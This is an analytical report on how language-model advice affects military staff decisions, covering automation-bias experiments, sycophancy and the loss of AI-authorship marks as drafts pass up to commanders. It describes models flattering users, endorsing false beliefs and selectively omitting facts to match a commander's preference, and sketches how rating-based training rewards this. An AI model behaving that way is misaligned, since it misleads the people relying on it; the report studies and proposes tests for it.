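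Explanations that did not logically support the verdict were less persuasive, so the ability to follow an argument seems to give some protection even to people who do not know the subject. That ability would not help against a logical explanation based on a false claim.

The deceptive explanations also changed beliefs more than honest ones did. This may be partly because people who already believe a true headline can't become much more convinced when an honest explanation confirms it.

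In *The Impact of AI Generated Content on Decision Making*, Li, Chen and Demartini (2026) compared people's decisions inside and outside their fields. Thirty students, half of them from chemical or environmental engineering, gave their opinions on eight topics, four of which required some knowledge of chemistry. They then read five short texts on each topic, some written by AI and some by people. The more familiar they said a topic was, the less likely they were to change their minds. In interviews, students with a chemistry background described working through the reasoning, while the others relied more on the conclusions.

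The researchers had checked all the texts for accuracy, so people who changed their minds were not necessarily mistaken. The study measures how open people were to persuasion, not how readily they accepted wrong advice. Still, relying on conclusions is a bad way to read an estimate that draws an unsound conclusion from sound facts.

### Knowing about AI

Officers who know how models fail should be harder to mislead, and *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this. Participants used data about university students to predict which would drop out. They made a first choice, saw a suggestion from an AI that was right 73% of the time, and then made a final choice. One group of 74 people also saw a written explanation of which data had mattered most.

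The figures below cover only the cases in that group where the AI disagreed with the person's first choice. The second row, for example, is the share of cases in which people switched when they had been right and the AI was wrong.

| | New to AI | Some experience of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the AI was right | 76.7% | 51.1% |
| Switched when the AI was wrong | 73.3% | 36.9% |
| Gap | 3.4 points | 14.2 points |

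People who were new to AI followed its advice almost regardless of whether it was right. Those with experience were better at telling good advice from bad, but they turned down about half of the good advice. If rejecting good advice is as harmful as following bad advice, their caution helps only when the AI is right in less than 59% of disagreements (36.4 ÷ 62.0), so newcomers would get more answers right with a very good model.

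These results are exploratory because the researchers designed the study to answer other questions. The explanations also described a simple statistical model instead of arguing for an answer as a chatbot would. Across all the formats, the difference was much smaller. People with AI experience switched to a wrong answer 32.3% of the time, and newcomers did so 40.2% of the time.

Many participants probably hadn't read the explanations properly. The researchers hid an instruction in one of them, telling people to pick the wrong option, and 87% missed it. The AI had agreed with everyone's first choice in that case, which gave them little reason to read on. An officer who finds that the model agrees with them may be just as likely to skip its explanation.

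A headquarters can train its officers, so the most useful evidence comes from a trial of doctors who had been trained in AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Between June and August 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors.

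Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the flawed group was 14.0 points lower on reasoning and 18.3 points lower on the share of cases in which the physician's leading diagnosis was correct. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the drops on those cases were about twice as large, at 28 points for reasoning and 37 points for leading diagnosis.

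NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians consulted the model, and calls the danger a "fluency trap". The trial did not vary fluency, so it can't show that smooth wording was to blame. It also had no untrained group, so the course may have helped a good deal and still left the physicians vulnerable. Because every physician had access to the model, the trial can't show whether those with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

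The West Point figures also provide little evidence that AI education protects against over-trust. Cadets scored well above the public on knowledge and experience of AI, but in the adjusted analysis these scores did not predict who would follow wrong advice. Something else about the cadets seems to explain why their results differed from the public's, perhaps their military training or how seriously they took the task.

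Professionals can also rely too little on a model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% with a language model and 74% without one, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians working without it. Kahn and colleagues give a military example from 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes disregarded correct information from the ship's combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner.

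### Knowing the situation

An officer who knows little about bridges or AI can still reject a planned route because they have seen a hole in the road. In the 2026 study with exam problems, people who said they knew the answer immediately judged the model's answers most accurately when they saw no explanation.

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested people who could see the situation for themselves. In 2024, 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy each watched 12 short films of a stranger approaching friendly troops and decided whether to shoot. Some films had labels like those from an object-recognition AI, and some of the labels were wrong.

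Neither right nor wrong labels made a significant difference to the trainees' decisions. In one set of films, the trainees made more wrong decisions when the stranger carried a camera instead of a rifle, so correct labels could have helped them there. The researchers had warned them that labels might be wrong, which may explain why the trainees ignored them. The estimates are also imprecise, so the labels could have had some effect.

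A staff planning an attack can't see most of what it is deciding about, so it builds up its picture over hours from maps, reports and conversations. A model's draft may arrive before that picture exists. In Spillner's study, people who had spent longer on their own first choice were less likely to change it. Students at the Marine Corps' Command and Staff College used a language model more during mission analysis than in later planning steps, according to War on the Rocks. Mission analysis comes near the start, when officers know least about the problem, so they may be using the model most when they are least able to correct its mistakes.

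One brigade staff used AI in a way that avoids some of this. In its account for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, AI "took a back seat" while the officers developed courses of action. The brigade's executive officer later used an AI tool to write pointed questions for the staff, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through half an hour early. The officers had to answer using their own knowledge of the situation. This is the brigade's own description, and nobody measured whether the questions exposed any errors.

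### How far civilian results carry over

The civilian experiments probably exaggerate the danger for officers reading advice in their own specialty. The cadets and the very experienced radiologists followed wrong advice less often than their comparison groups. An engineer reading advice about a bridge also has tables to consult and colleagues to ask, and knows that a mistake could kill somebody.

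The civilian figures may better describe officers reading outside their specialty, as commanders often do. A former infantry officer who commands a brigade has to read about fuel, radio networks and medical evacuation. *Augmentation or erosion?* found experience valuable in the reader's own field, but there is less reason to expect it to help in other fields. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often.

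Long use of an accurate system could also make over-trust worse in a headquarters than in a laboratory. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Most participants in the quiz experiments had only just started using their AI system. A staff that has used a good model for six months has seen it give hundreds of correct answers and will probably have stopped looking for mistakes.

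Much of an estimate also concerns the future. The Army War College article *From Reliability to Fit* asks how a commander can know whether it is prudent to act on a model's prediction. Even an expert can usually say only that a prediction is implausible, not that it is wrong.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied the wording or explanations of a model-written staff product and tested the versions on officers. The Army War College trials with staff officers examined what the models could do. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges how far they would trust imaginary AI systems, but gave them no advice to accept or reject. The officers' average trust rose from 0.59 to 0.70, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the described precision of the system went from moderate to the maximum.

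Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, tested a language model that advised people during a simulated operation to protect a sensitive site. The advice was credible but did not measurably improve performance, and it distracted people when they were busy. However, the participants were ten employees of a defence company, none with military experience, and all received the same style of advice.

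A better experiment would give officers draft estimates with the same facts and planted errors, written in either plain or polished prose, with or without reasons. The officers would use the estimates to prepare a briefing, and the researchers would count how many of the wrong and right statements they included.

The same experiment could separate the effects of expertise in the field, knowledge of AI and familiarity with the situation. Logistics and intelligence officers could each read one estimate from their own field and one from the other's. Half of the officers, chosen at random, could take a course on AI beforehand. Half, chosen in a separate random draw, could spend an hour with the maps and reports before they saw the model's draft.

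It would need a lot of officers. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% level of significance, the number of planted errors that each group must judge is about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of wrong statements that the two groups accept. If officers accepted 60% of them in polished prose and 45% in plain prose, n would be 170. Suppose each officer reads four planted errors, and officers who miss one are somewhat more likely to miss the others (a correlation of 0.2). Each group then needs 68 officers, or 136 in total.

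That would show whether polish matters. Testing whether expertise reduces its effect means comparing two differences, which takes about four times as many people if the reduction is also 15 points. This would require roughly 540 officers in total, more than twice the number of cadets in the West Point experiment. Having each officer read both a plain and a polished estimate, on different problems, would considerably reduce the number needed.

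## Rationales that agree with the commander

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what the user believes or seems to want. An experiment can give every officer the same draft estimate, but officers in a real headquarters write their own requests to the model, and their wording often reveals the answer they hope for. An officer may find sycophancy harder to notice than jargon or a confident tone, because the resulting mistake matches an opinion the officer already holds.

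### The warning in PLA Daily

In June 2026 PLA Daily, the newspaper of China's armed forces, warned that sycophancy was a "severe threat" to a military that relies more and more on automated systems. Liu described the article in English in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*. PLA Daily blamed developers' training methods and users' feedback, which together lead models to endorse even blatant errors. In command, intelligence and wargaming, sycophancy could harden a commander's prejudices and justify a choice the commander had already made, by distorting the assessment and ignoring the alternatives. The newspaper expected more miscalculations, losses and collateral damage.

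As Liu reports it, the warning is an argument from how training shapes models, not a finding from an incident or a test, and the call for action is general. It is still notable, because PLA Daily is keen on military AI. In April it had called AI a "core engine" that was reshaping warfare, according to the South China Morning Post. The Chinese military is buying the technology too. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* examined thousands of its procurement requests from 2023 and 2024 and found demand for decision-support systems, among much else. (CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University.)

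According to PLA Daily's November article on uncertainty in command, *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026), AI has embedded uncertainty in every link of the chain, where it is harder to see, rather than removing it. In December, the newspaper's *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* (2026) argued that algorithms cannot replace human judgement or take ultimate responsibility.

### American versions of the worry

CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making*, published in April 2025, covers much of the same ground, although its summary does not mention sycophancy. It warns that language models can present errors confidently, make up justifications and lead users to accept bad recommendations. It separately lists confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, as a weakness of the user. The Chinese warning in effect combines the model's made-up justifications with the user's bias, since it describes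 a model supplying reasons for what the commander already leans towards.

CSET is much more specific about what to do. It recommends that commanders set conditions for when units may use a system, that operators train and qualify on it, and that units recertify regularly. It also wants each unit to have an officer responsible for AI and to keep records of errors and harms. Records would be especially useful for sycophancy, since they could show how often it misleads a headquarters. But people may be least likely to record this error, because the answer pleased the person who asked.

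CSET's researchers, like PLA Daily, want armies to use more AI. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) report in *Beyond Targeting* that 20 people in an American corps used one system to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. They argue that AI tools could bring similar gains to ammunition resupply and air sortie planning, but that both uses would bring new risks.

The best-known U.S. remark on the subject came from Maj. Gen. Hank Taylor, the top U.S. Army officer in Korea, who told a convention in 2025 that "Chat and I are really close lately". According to Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026), Taylor mentioned using the technology to predict supply shortfalls, but he also talked about making personal decisions with a chatbot and encouraged subordinates to do the same. His remark shows that he used a chatbot and liked it, but it isn't evidence that the chatbot misled anyone.

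Crispin Burke, who wrote the article, worries more about the position such officers hold. The user gives a chatbot only one side of any dispute. Burke cites an Army War College study that found the Army's senior leaders tend to be less willing than the general population to seek out opposing views, and concludes that these leaders now have a personal "yes man" available at all hours.

Kwik (2025) argues in *Digital Yes-Men* that sycophancy worsens existing biases in the short term and leads whole organisations to over-trust AI in the long term. The Asser Institute's summary of the paper gives the example of an officer who wants to hear that a target is clear of civilians. The model confirms it, although a family has just moved in to shelter from the bombing. Kwik presents the argument as theory and has no measurements from a headquarters.

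### How ratings reward agreement

Much of the problem seems to come from training on human ratings, which also makes models sound confident. The Asser Institute notes that raters tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs. The human writing that models learn from is also already mostly polite and affirming.

A little arithmetic shows how this can teach a model to endorse mistakes. Suppose that a request reveals a false belief, which the rater shares. One answer agrees with it and the other corrects it. Let k be the share of such requests on which the rater can check the facts, and therefore picks the correction. On the rest, the rater picks the agreeable answer with probability a. Then

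P(agreeable answer wins) = (1 − k) × a

If raters who can't check the facts prefer the agreeable answer 75% of the time, that answer wins more than half the time whenever raters can check fewer than a third of the requests. Training then pushes the model towards agreeing with false beliefs, even though every rater who checked the facts voted against the agreeable answer.

A capable model might also learn which kinds of claim raters check. It would then correct a commander's error about the width of a river but agree with the commander's prediction of what the enemy will do on the far bank. This is a guess about the effects of training, but if it is right, the model will agree most readily on the questions where officers are least able to tell that the agreement is unwarranted.

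A model is sometimes right to change its answer because of what the user writes. If a commander writes "I was at the ford this morning and the water was waist-deep", the model should use that evidence, but "I'd like to use the ford" gives it no information about the depth of the water.

### True facts, chosen to please

Most commanders have met flattery and can discount a reply that merely calls their plan excellent, but a reply that gives several good reasons for the plan is harder to discount.

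China Youth Daily's *AI越“懂你”，青年越需要“我再想想”* (2026) distinguishes praise that lacks evidence from true reasons that the model has selected to suit the user. In its example, a graduate with two job offers already leans towards the better-paid one and asks whether young people should earn money first. The model can truthfully reply that financial independence matters, that a starting salary affects later ones and that big cities are expensive. If it plays down the work itself and the long-term career, it has turned an open question into the answer the graduate wanted, even though the graduate could check every sentence and find no error.

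Most of the usual checks, such as looking up citations, redoing sums and looking for contradictions, test what the model wrote and don't reveal what it left out. To notice an omission, a reader has to know what a fair answer would have included, and a reader who already knows that has less need of the model.

### What researchers have measured

Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested how the wording of a false belief affects whether a model goes along with it. They took 3,462 facts, such as the capital of France, and wrote a false version of each in 19 styles, including "The capital of France might be London" and "Remember that London is the capital of France". After each statement, they asked the model two yes-or-no questions, in this example whether London was the capital and whether Paris was. Asking both questions guards against a model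 that prefers to answer "no".

For each model, the researchers kept only the facts that it got right when they asked without the false statement. Every case of agreement therefore replaced an answer the model could give correctly. Their measure is

context-following rate = C ÷ (C + M)

where C counts the cases in which both answers fit the false statement, and M counts those in which both fit the facts.

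Across 16 models, the most persuasive styles included formal wording, commands such as "Remember that", appeals to authority and talking to the model as if to a small child. Models were less likely to follow a belief that the user expressed with "might", phrased as a question or attributed to somebody's brother. "Definitely" did not stand out significantly in either direction, so hedging seems to matter more than emphasis. This is awkward for a headquarters, because a commander's guidance is usually formal, often phrased as a command and backed by authority. If the result carries over, a commander who writes "I might prefer the northern site" should get a franker answer than one who writes "Remember that the northern site is better".

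This result may not carry over to the models that staffs will use. Du and colleagues tested open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. In two of the three model families, the larger models followed false beliefs less. Instruction-trained models also mostly followed them less than the raw versions did, which is surprising if such training makes models more agreeable. One likely reason is that a raw model only continues a text, so a false opening steers what comes next. The instruction-trained version of Qwen3-8B was an exception, agreeing with the false belief 18.1% more than the raw version.

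The measure also mixes sycophancy with ordinary cooperation. When a user writes "Suppose London is the capital of France", a model that then says London is the capital is doing what the user asked. Also, none of the statements expressed a wish. A model that still names Paris could defer to the user on which plan is best, where it has no stored fact to rely on.

A 2026 study in *Science*, which China Youth Daily describes, comes closer to that kind of question. It compared 11 leading models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. If people endorsed 40 of 100 actions, for example, the models would endorse about 60. After a single exchange with a sycophantic model about a personal conflict, participants were more certain they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship. They also trusted and preferred the sycophantic answers,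 so a developer who trains on users' ratings will reward the behaviour that misled them.

In a Princeton experiment, a chatbot's default replies made people more confident but brought them no closer to the truth. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) links the experiment to the American military's use of such tools.

Developers can worsen this problem by trying to make a model pleasant. Li (2026), in *AI越“懂你”，我们越要保持清醒*, describes an Oxford study in *Nature* in which researchers trained five models to be warmer. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points on tasks such as fact-checking and medical questions. They were also about 40% more likely to agree with a falsehood when the user sounded sad or stated a mistaken view. A tired officer who has just lost vehicles on a road might sound much like that, and a headquarters probably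 has little need for a warm model.

### One river crossing, asked three ways

Suppose a brigade must cross a river tonight at one of two sites, North or South. An officer gives a model the same four facts three times, each time in a new conversation. The first request is neutral and asks only which site the brigade should use. The second adds "The commander is inclined to cross at North", and the third adds "The commander is inclined to cross at South". The answers below are invented.

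| Fact in every request | Favours | Neutral answer | Commander leans North | Commander leans South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing takes 3 hours at North and 5 at South | North | Included | Included | Left out |
| The road to North is paved; the track to South is soft after rain | North | Included | Included | Left out |
| An enemy post overlooks North | South | Included | Left out | Included |
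| Woods hide South from the enemy | South | Included | Left out | Included |
| Recommended site | | South | North | South |

When the commander leans North, the model changes its recommendation to North, on the grounds that North is quicker and has the better road. Both statements are true, but they leave out that the crossing is in full view of the enemy. A commander who checks them will find them correct and may send the brigade across.

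The answer in the last column makes the same recommendation as the neutral answer but no longer mentions that the track is soft. Anyone who compared only the recommendations would miss this omission and conclude that the commander's preference had no effect. South may still be the better site, but the brigade needs to know about the track in time to lay matting, or its trucks will sink.

The facts, including those about the river, were the same in all three requests, so they cannot explain why the reasons changed, though the commander's preference can. The neutral answer may still be wrong, since the model may have misjudged how much the enemy post matters. A short answer also has to leave something out, so not every omission is a distortion. Omissions suggest distortion when most of the missing facts count against what the commander wants. Before running the test, an officer can list the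 facts that any fair answer must include, and afterwards count how many are missing on each side.

### Counting reversals

One crossing could be a fluke, since models often give different answers to the same question. A headquarters could test its own model on a larger set:

1. Write 100 questions with two options each, and put all the relevant facts in the request.
2. Ask each question neutrally, twice, in separate conversations.
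3. Ask it again, adding that the commander prefers whichever option the model did not choose the first time.
4. Count how many answers switch to the commander's option, and compare that with how many changed between the two neutral requests.

Suppose 31 of 100 answers switch when the commander prefers the other option, and six of 100 change when the officer only repeats the question. The preference accounts for about 25 reversals per 100 answers, give or take roughly ten. The conversations have to be kept separate because some chatbots carry over information from earlier ones. Officers should also word the preference the way their commander does, given what Du and colleagues found about style.

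If the questions have known answers, the test can also show how strongly the model's agreement indicates that the commander is right. Suppose the model gets 80 of the 100 right when asked neutrally, and that of the 31 answers that switch, 20 go from right to wrong and 11 from wrong to right. Suppose also that no answer changes when the commander's preference already matches it.

If each question is asked twice, once with the commander preferring the right option and once with the commander preferring the wrong one, there are 200 requests in all. The model agrees with the commander 91 times when the commander is right (80 + 11) and 40 times when the commander is wrong (20 + 20).

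| | Preference kept from the model | Preference stated |
|---|---|---|
| Model agrees with the commander, of 200 | 100 | 131 |
| Commander is right when the model agrees | 80% | 69% |
| Commander is wrong when the model disagrees | 80% | 87% |

When a commander states a preference, a sycophantic model agrees more often, and its agreement becomes less informative. A commander who knows that the model is 80% accurate, and so treats its agreement as 80% likely to be right, over-trusts it by 11 points. The model's objections become more reliable because it makes them despite its tendency to agree. The commander should therefore discount the model's agreement and take its objections very seriously.

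### Human yes-men

Small Wars Journal concedes that commanders have always had sycophantic subordinates, and quotes a senior leader's view that people become less honest with an officer as the officer rises in rank. FPRI (2025), an American think tank, describes Chinese subordinates filtering intelligence to suit their leaders. War on the Rocks interprets China's purges of senior officers as a sign that Xi Jinping distrusts human commanders, and its turn to AI as an attempt to make up for them. If that is right, a model that also tells leaders what they want to hear would defeat much of the purpose.

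A model has some advantages over a staff officer who is afraid to disagree with the commander. It has no career at risk, and an officer can leave the commander's preference out of the request, whereas the staff usually knows that preference before being asked for advice. An officer can also run the reversal test on a model in an afternoon.

The strongest reason to expect models to do worse is that many people will use the same one. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that shared models reduce the variety of views that lets people notice what a model misses. Suppose that five section chiefs each have a 30% chance of raising a serious objection to the commander's plan, independently of one another. The chance that at least one speaks up is

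1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83

Suppose five staff officers each have an independent 30% chance of raising an objection. The commander then has about an 83% chance of hearing it. If all five instead take their views from one model that raises the objection 60% of the time, they will all raise it or all miss it. The commander's chance of hearing it falls to 60%, even though the model is twice as likely as any one officer to raise it. Real officers are not independent either, since the commander's expression might silence all five.

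The *Science* study compared models with people, but those people were presumably not subordinates whose careers depended on the person asking. To test whether models are worse than staffs, researchers would have to give both the same problems, choosing the commander's preference at random and including one decisive fact against it. They could then count how often the recommendation followed the preference and how often the decisive fact reached the commander, and ask how confident the commander felt afterwards. The human half would need many more participants, because each staff can answer only one version of a problem, while a model can answer every version without remembering the others.

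The experiment should also include staffs that use a model, because headquarters are unlikely to replace their officers with one. If those staffs pass on the decisive fact less often than officers working alone, the model is making the advice the commander receives worse, even if the model's own answers are franker than any single officer's.

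## How AI authorship disappears on the way to a briefing

Commanders who know that a language model wrote a recommendation can read its sources, give its agreement less weight, or have someone ask the question again in neutral words. They have no reason to do any of this if they think a captain wrote it. In a large headquarters, several officers may handle a paragraph before the commander sees it, and each may have a good reason to remove a sign that a model wrote it.

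### GenAI.mil

Nearly everyone who writes for the American military can now use a language model. On 9 December 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) launched GenAI.mil, a website offering commercial language models (CDAO, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*, 2025). At first the only model was Google's Gemini. Staff learned of the site from a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI", and some wondered if hackers had sent it.

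DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* reported complaints that the Pentagon had provided no comprehensive guides or formal training. The Pentagon's own article, *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025), pointed readers to online training and noted that the tool reminds users to double-check everything. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told everyone to start "immediately", so many people probably began without training.

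Early users of one language-model tool told DefenseScoop that they or their colleagues were using it for memorandums, performance reviews and orders. An infantry corporal wrote entire standard operating procedures with its help. A reservist found its training plans acceptable but generic and lacking in doctrinal terms. An officer who adds the proper terms to such a draft also removes one of the few clues that a model wrote it.

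Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told an audience on 12 June 2026 that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). This often-quoted figure is probably too high for daily use. Two weeks later, CDAO (2026) put the number of people who had ever used GenAI.mil at over 1.6 million. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) reports that another official put the total at 1.7 million in September, with about 500,000 using the platform nearly every day. A day after Harper's article, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure higher than that total, so the officials presumably counted differently or used figures from different dates.

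The Pentagon's generative AI portal now offers more models too. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported the addition of Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August 2026. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, described its version of ChatGPT as a tool for "document-heavy unclassified work", including planning, policy and logistics.

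GenAI.mil does not yet handle classified information, so few real war plans should pass through it. Michael said in June that its users at the unclassified level were average employees, not people fighting a war. But officials plan to put the same kind of model on secret and top-secret networks, and users may well carry over habits they formed on office paperwork.

### The work of an action officer

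At the Pentagon, much of the writing falls to action officers, the staff who handle the daily business of a large organisation. Canter (2026), in *Automating the Action Officer*, who has done the job at the Pentagon and the White House, divides it into five stages:

1. Requirement: a task arrives, sometimes in writing and sometimes as a half-formed remark from a superior.
2. Assignment: the organisation decides who will do or coordinate the work.
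3. Analysis: the officer frames the problem and breaks it into manageable parts.
4. Deliverable: the officer produces a paper, a course of action or a decision briefing.
5. Implementation: someone follows the task through until it is finished.

Canter argues that agencies can and should automate much of this work. Action officers still make charts, write papers and coordinate between offices much as they did in 1956, and senior leaders complain that the work is slow. Michael gave the example of an annual report to Congress that would take 200 hours of staff time without AI and five with it.

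Jacob Glassman, another Pentagon official, had a short-handed team write such a report with GenAI.mil. About a week later the team told Glassman that it was their best in five years, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). This is weak evidence of quality, because the team was judging its own work and Glassman did not name the report. The time saved is easier to believe, and a staff that spends less time on routine reports has more for hard problems.

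Canter also warns that too much automation would erode officers' critical thinking and break the chain of human accountability. Assignment and implementation look fairly safe to automate first, because a task sent to the wrong office usually comes back. Automating analysis and the deliverable is riskier. If a model does both, the officer can end up with a finished paper without ever having framed the problem, and the paper then goes to people who know even less about how it was produced.

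### One paragraph on its way to a slide

Suppose that a logistics captain gives Gemini a fuel report dated 11 May and asks for a paragraph on how long the brigade can keep attacking if it advances 40 km a day. The report omits 2nd Battalion, so the model assumes that this battalion has as much fuel as the others. The paragraph then goes through four handovers. (The whole example is invented.)

| Stage | Text | Dropped at this step |
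|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | The brigade can probably attack for about three days at 40 km a day. The report of 11 May omits 2nd Battalion, so its fuel is an estimate. | |
| Logistics estimate | The same text, with a source note for the report and "Drafted with AI" at the foot of the page | The prompt and the model's name |
| Section summary | Fuel will probably last about three days at 40 km a day. 2nd Battalion's fuel is an estimate. | The source note, the report's date and the AI mark |
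| Consolidated briefing | Fuel will probably last three days. | The daily distance and the gap in the data |
| Commander's slide | FUEL: 3 DAYS | "Probably" |

Everyone in this chain has done ordinary staff work. The captain leaves out the prompt because an estimate has no heading for it. The section chief cuts several pages to half a page and drops the footers and source notes, which seem to belong to the longer document. The officer who consolidates the briefing has to fit every section's summary onto slides, and shortens the summaries again to do so.

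The losses still matter. Without the daily distance, nobody can see that the figure depends on it. If the plan changes to 60 km a day, fuel for 120 km will last two days, but the slide will still show three. Without the report's date, nobody asks for a newer report. The missing sentence about 2nd Battalion is probably the worst loss, because one phone call could have replaced the estimate with a real figure. Losing "probably" matters less, since models use such words inconsistently.

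Citations can also disappear. In December 2025 a defence official told DefenseScoop that Gemini on GenAI.mil seemed to draw on stored web pages unless the user switched this off, and called this "catastrophic for accuracy". Google reportedly put citation markers beside such content. If an officer copies a sentence without its marker, a figure from a website looks like one from the brigade's own records.

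Staffs were losing caveats long before they had language models. But a captain who worked out the three-day figure by hand would probably remember guessing at 2nd Battalion's fuel, and could tell the commander when asked. If the captain pasted in a model's answer instead, they may have to go back to the chat to find out whether the fuel was a guess, and the commander will not suggest that without knowing there was a chat.

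### How much survives four handovers

If a caveat has a 70% chance of surviving each handover, the chance that it reaches the commander is

0.7⁴ = 0.24

So the commander sees about one caveat in four, even though each officer passes on most of the caveats they receive. For a caveat to have a 90% chance of reaching the commander, each officer would have to pass it on about 97% of the time.

This calculation treats every caveat alike, but a good editor is more likely to keep the important ones. Suppose half the caveats are vital and half are minor, and each officer keeps 95% of the vital ones they receive and 45% of the minor ones. The average at the first handover is still 70%, but 81% of the vital caveats and 4% of the minor ones reach the commander, which is roughly what a busy commander would want.

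The more hopeful figure depends on officers recognising which caveats are vital. An officer who can see neither the prompt nor the fuel report has little basis for judging this. A caveat can also become vital later, as the 40 km caveat does when the plan changes, and by then it may be gone.

### Three papers that agree

Commanders reasonably feel surer when several sections reach the same conclusion separately. Suppose that the intelligence, operations and logistics sections each submit a paper on whether the enemy will still hold a town on Friday, and that each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent and all three agree, the chance that they are right is

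0.8³ ÷ (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 0.98

If all three sections copied their answer from one model that is right 80% of the time, the chance that the answer is right is still 80%, even though all three agree. Intelligence analysts call this circular reporting, in which information from one source arrives through several channels and so seems to be confirmed.

Lopez wrote in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that users could now get "a first, second and third opinion". Having several models should help, but how much depends on how often they are wrong on the same questions. Three models might all read the same outdated report, for example, or have learned the same mistake from similar training text.

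| Where the three papers came from | Chance that they are right when they agree |
|---|---|
| Three sections with independent errors | 98% |
| Three models that share half their errors | 86% |
| One model, copied three times | 80% |

(In the middle row, each model is wrong 20% of the time. Something common to all three misleads them in 10% of cases, and the rest of their errors are independent.)

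A model can answer the same question differently in different chats, so three sections using it may disagree. Their disagreement would at least warn the commander that the question is close. When the papers agree and none mentions a model, the commander cannot tell which row of the table applies and will naturally assume the top one.

### What a signature shows

An officer's name on an estimate suggests that somebody has checked it, and some rules encourage that assumption. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* makes everyone responsible for verifying GenAI.mil output before using it officially, and holds the user accountable for the product. A signature therefore shows who is accountable, but not whether that person compared, for example, a fuel figure with the report it came from.

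A signature may also stand for much less reading than it used to. The 195 hours saved on Michael's report to Congress would have included typing and formatting, but presumably also reading the papers that the model now summarises.

More signatures may not help. Suppose four officers sign an estimate in turn. If each has a 50% chance of checking the fuel figure, regardless of what the others do, the chance that at least one checks it is 94% (1 − 0.5⁴). If each assumes that somebody else has checked it, and so checks only 10% of the time, the chance falls to 34% (1 − 0.9⁴), but the commander still receives a paper with four signatures.

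### An experiment on disclosure

Officers could remedy this by saying when they have used a model, but they may be trusted less for it. In *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (2026), Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins had 547 people read a short work email or social media post from somebody called JT, arguing for remote work. Participants were then told that JT had written it alone, that JT had used an AI tool to help, or that an AI tool had written all of it. They rated, from 1 to 7, how trustworthy JT seemed and how likely they were to use the information in forming their own opinion.

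| Who wrote the text, as told to readers | Trust: email | Trust: post | Would use it: email | Would use it: post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JT alone | 5.53 | 5.59 | 5.55 | 5.20 |
| JT with AI help | 5.38 | 4.80 | 5.46 | 4.74 |
| AI alone | 4.11 | 4.15 | 4.23 | 4.30 |

Participants thought disclosing AI use was important (5.40 out of 7) and did not expect a disclosure to lower their opinion of a text. Yet they trusted JT much less when AI had written everything. Sahebi and colleagues call this the disclosure paradox and warn that it gives people an incentive not to disclose AI use. They inferred the paradox by comparing participants' general opinions with their ratings of JT, and did not test AI-written texts with and without a disclosure.

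The email results matter most for a headquarters, and they are milder. In emails, AI help lowered trust in JT by only 0.15 points, a difference that could easily be chance, while full AI authorship lowered it by 1.42. So an officer whose whole paragraph came from a model has a good reason to call it "AI-assisted". If everyone does that, the label will cover anything from corrected spelling to a paper that nobody has read, and a commander will learn very little from it.

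The large penalty may also have been partly for JT's neglect. Participants in the AI-only group learned that the tool had worked without any "assistance or oversight" from JT, and it is sensible to distrust someone who sends out unchecked text. An officer who disclosed a machine draft and described how they had checked it might lose less trust, but the experiment did not test this. It also could not show whether disclosure helps readers catch mistakes, because the text was an opinion with no right answer.

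Readers can overlook an AI label even when nobody deletes it. The researchers excluded participants who could not say who had written the text, which reduced the sample from 642 to 547. In each of the two AI groups, about one person in six said that a human alone had written it, moments after reading otherwise.

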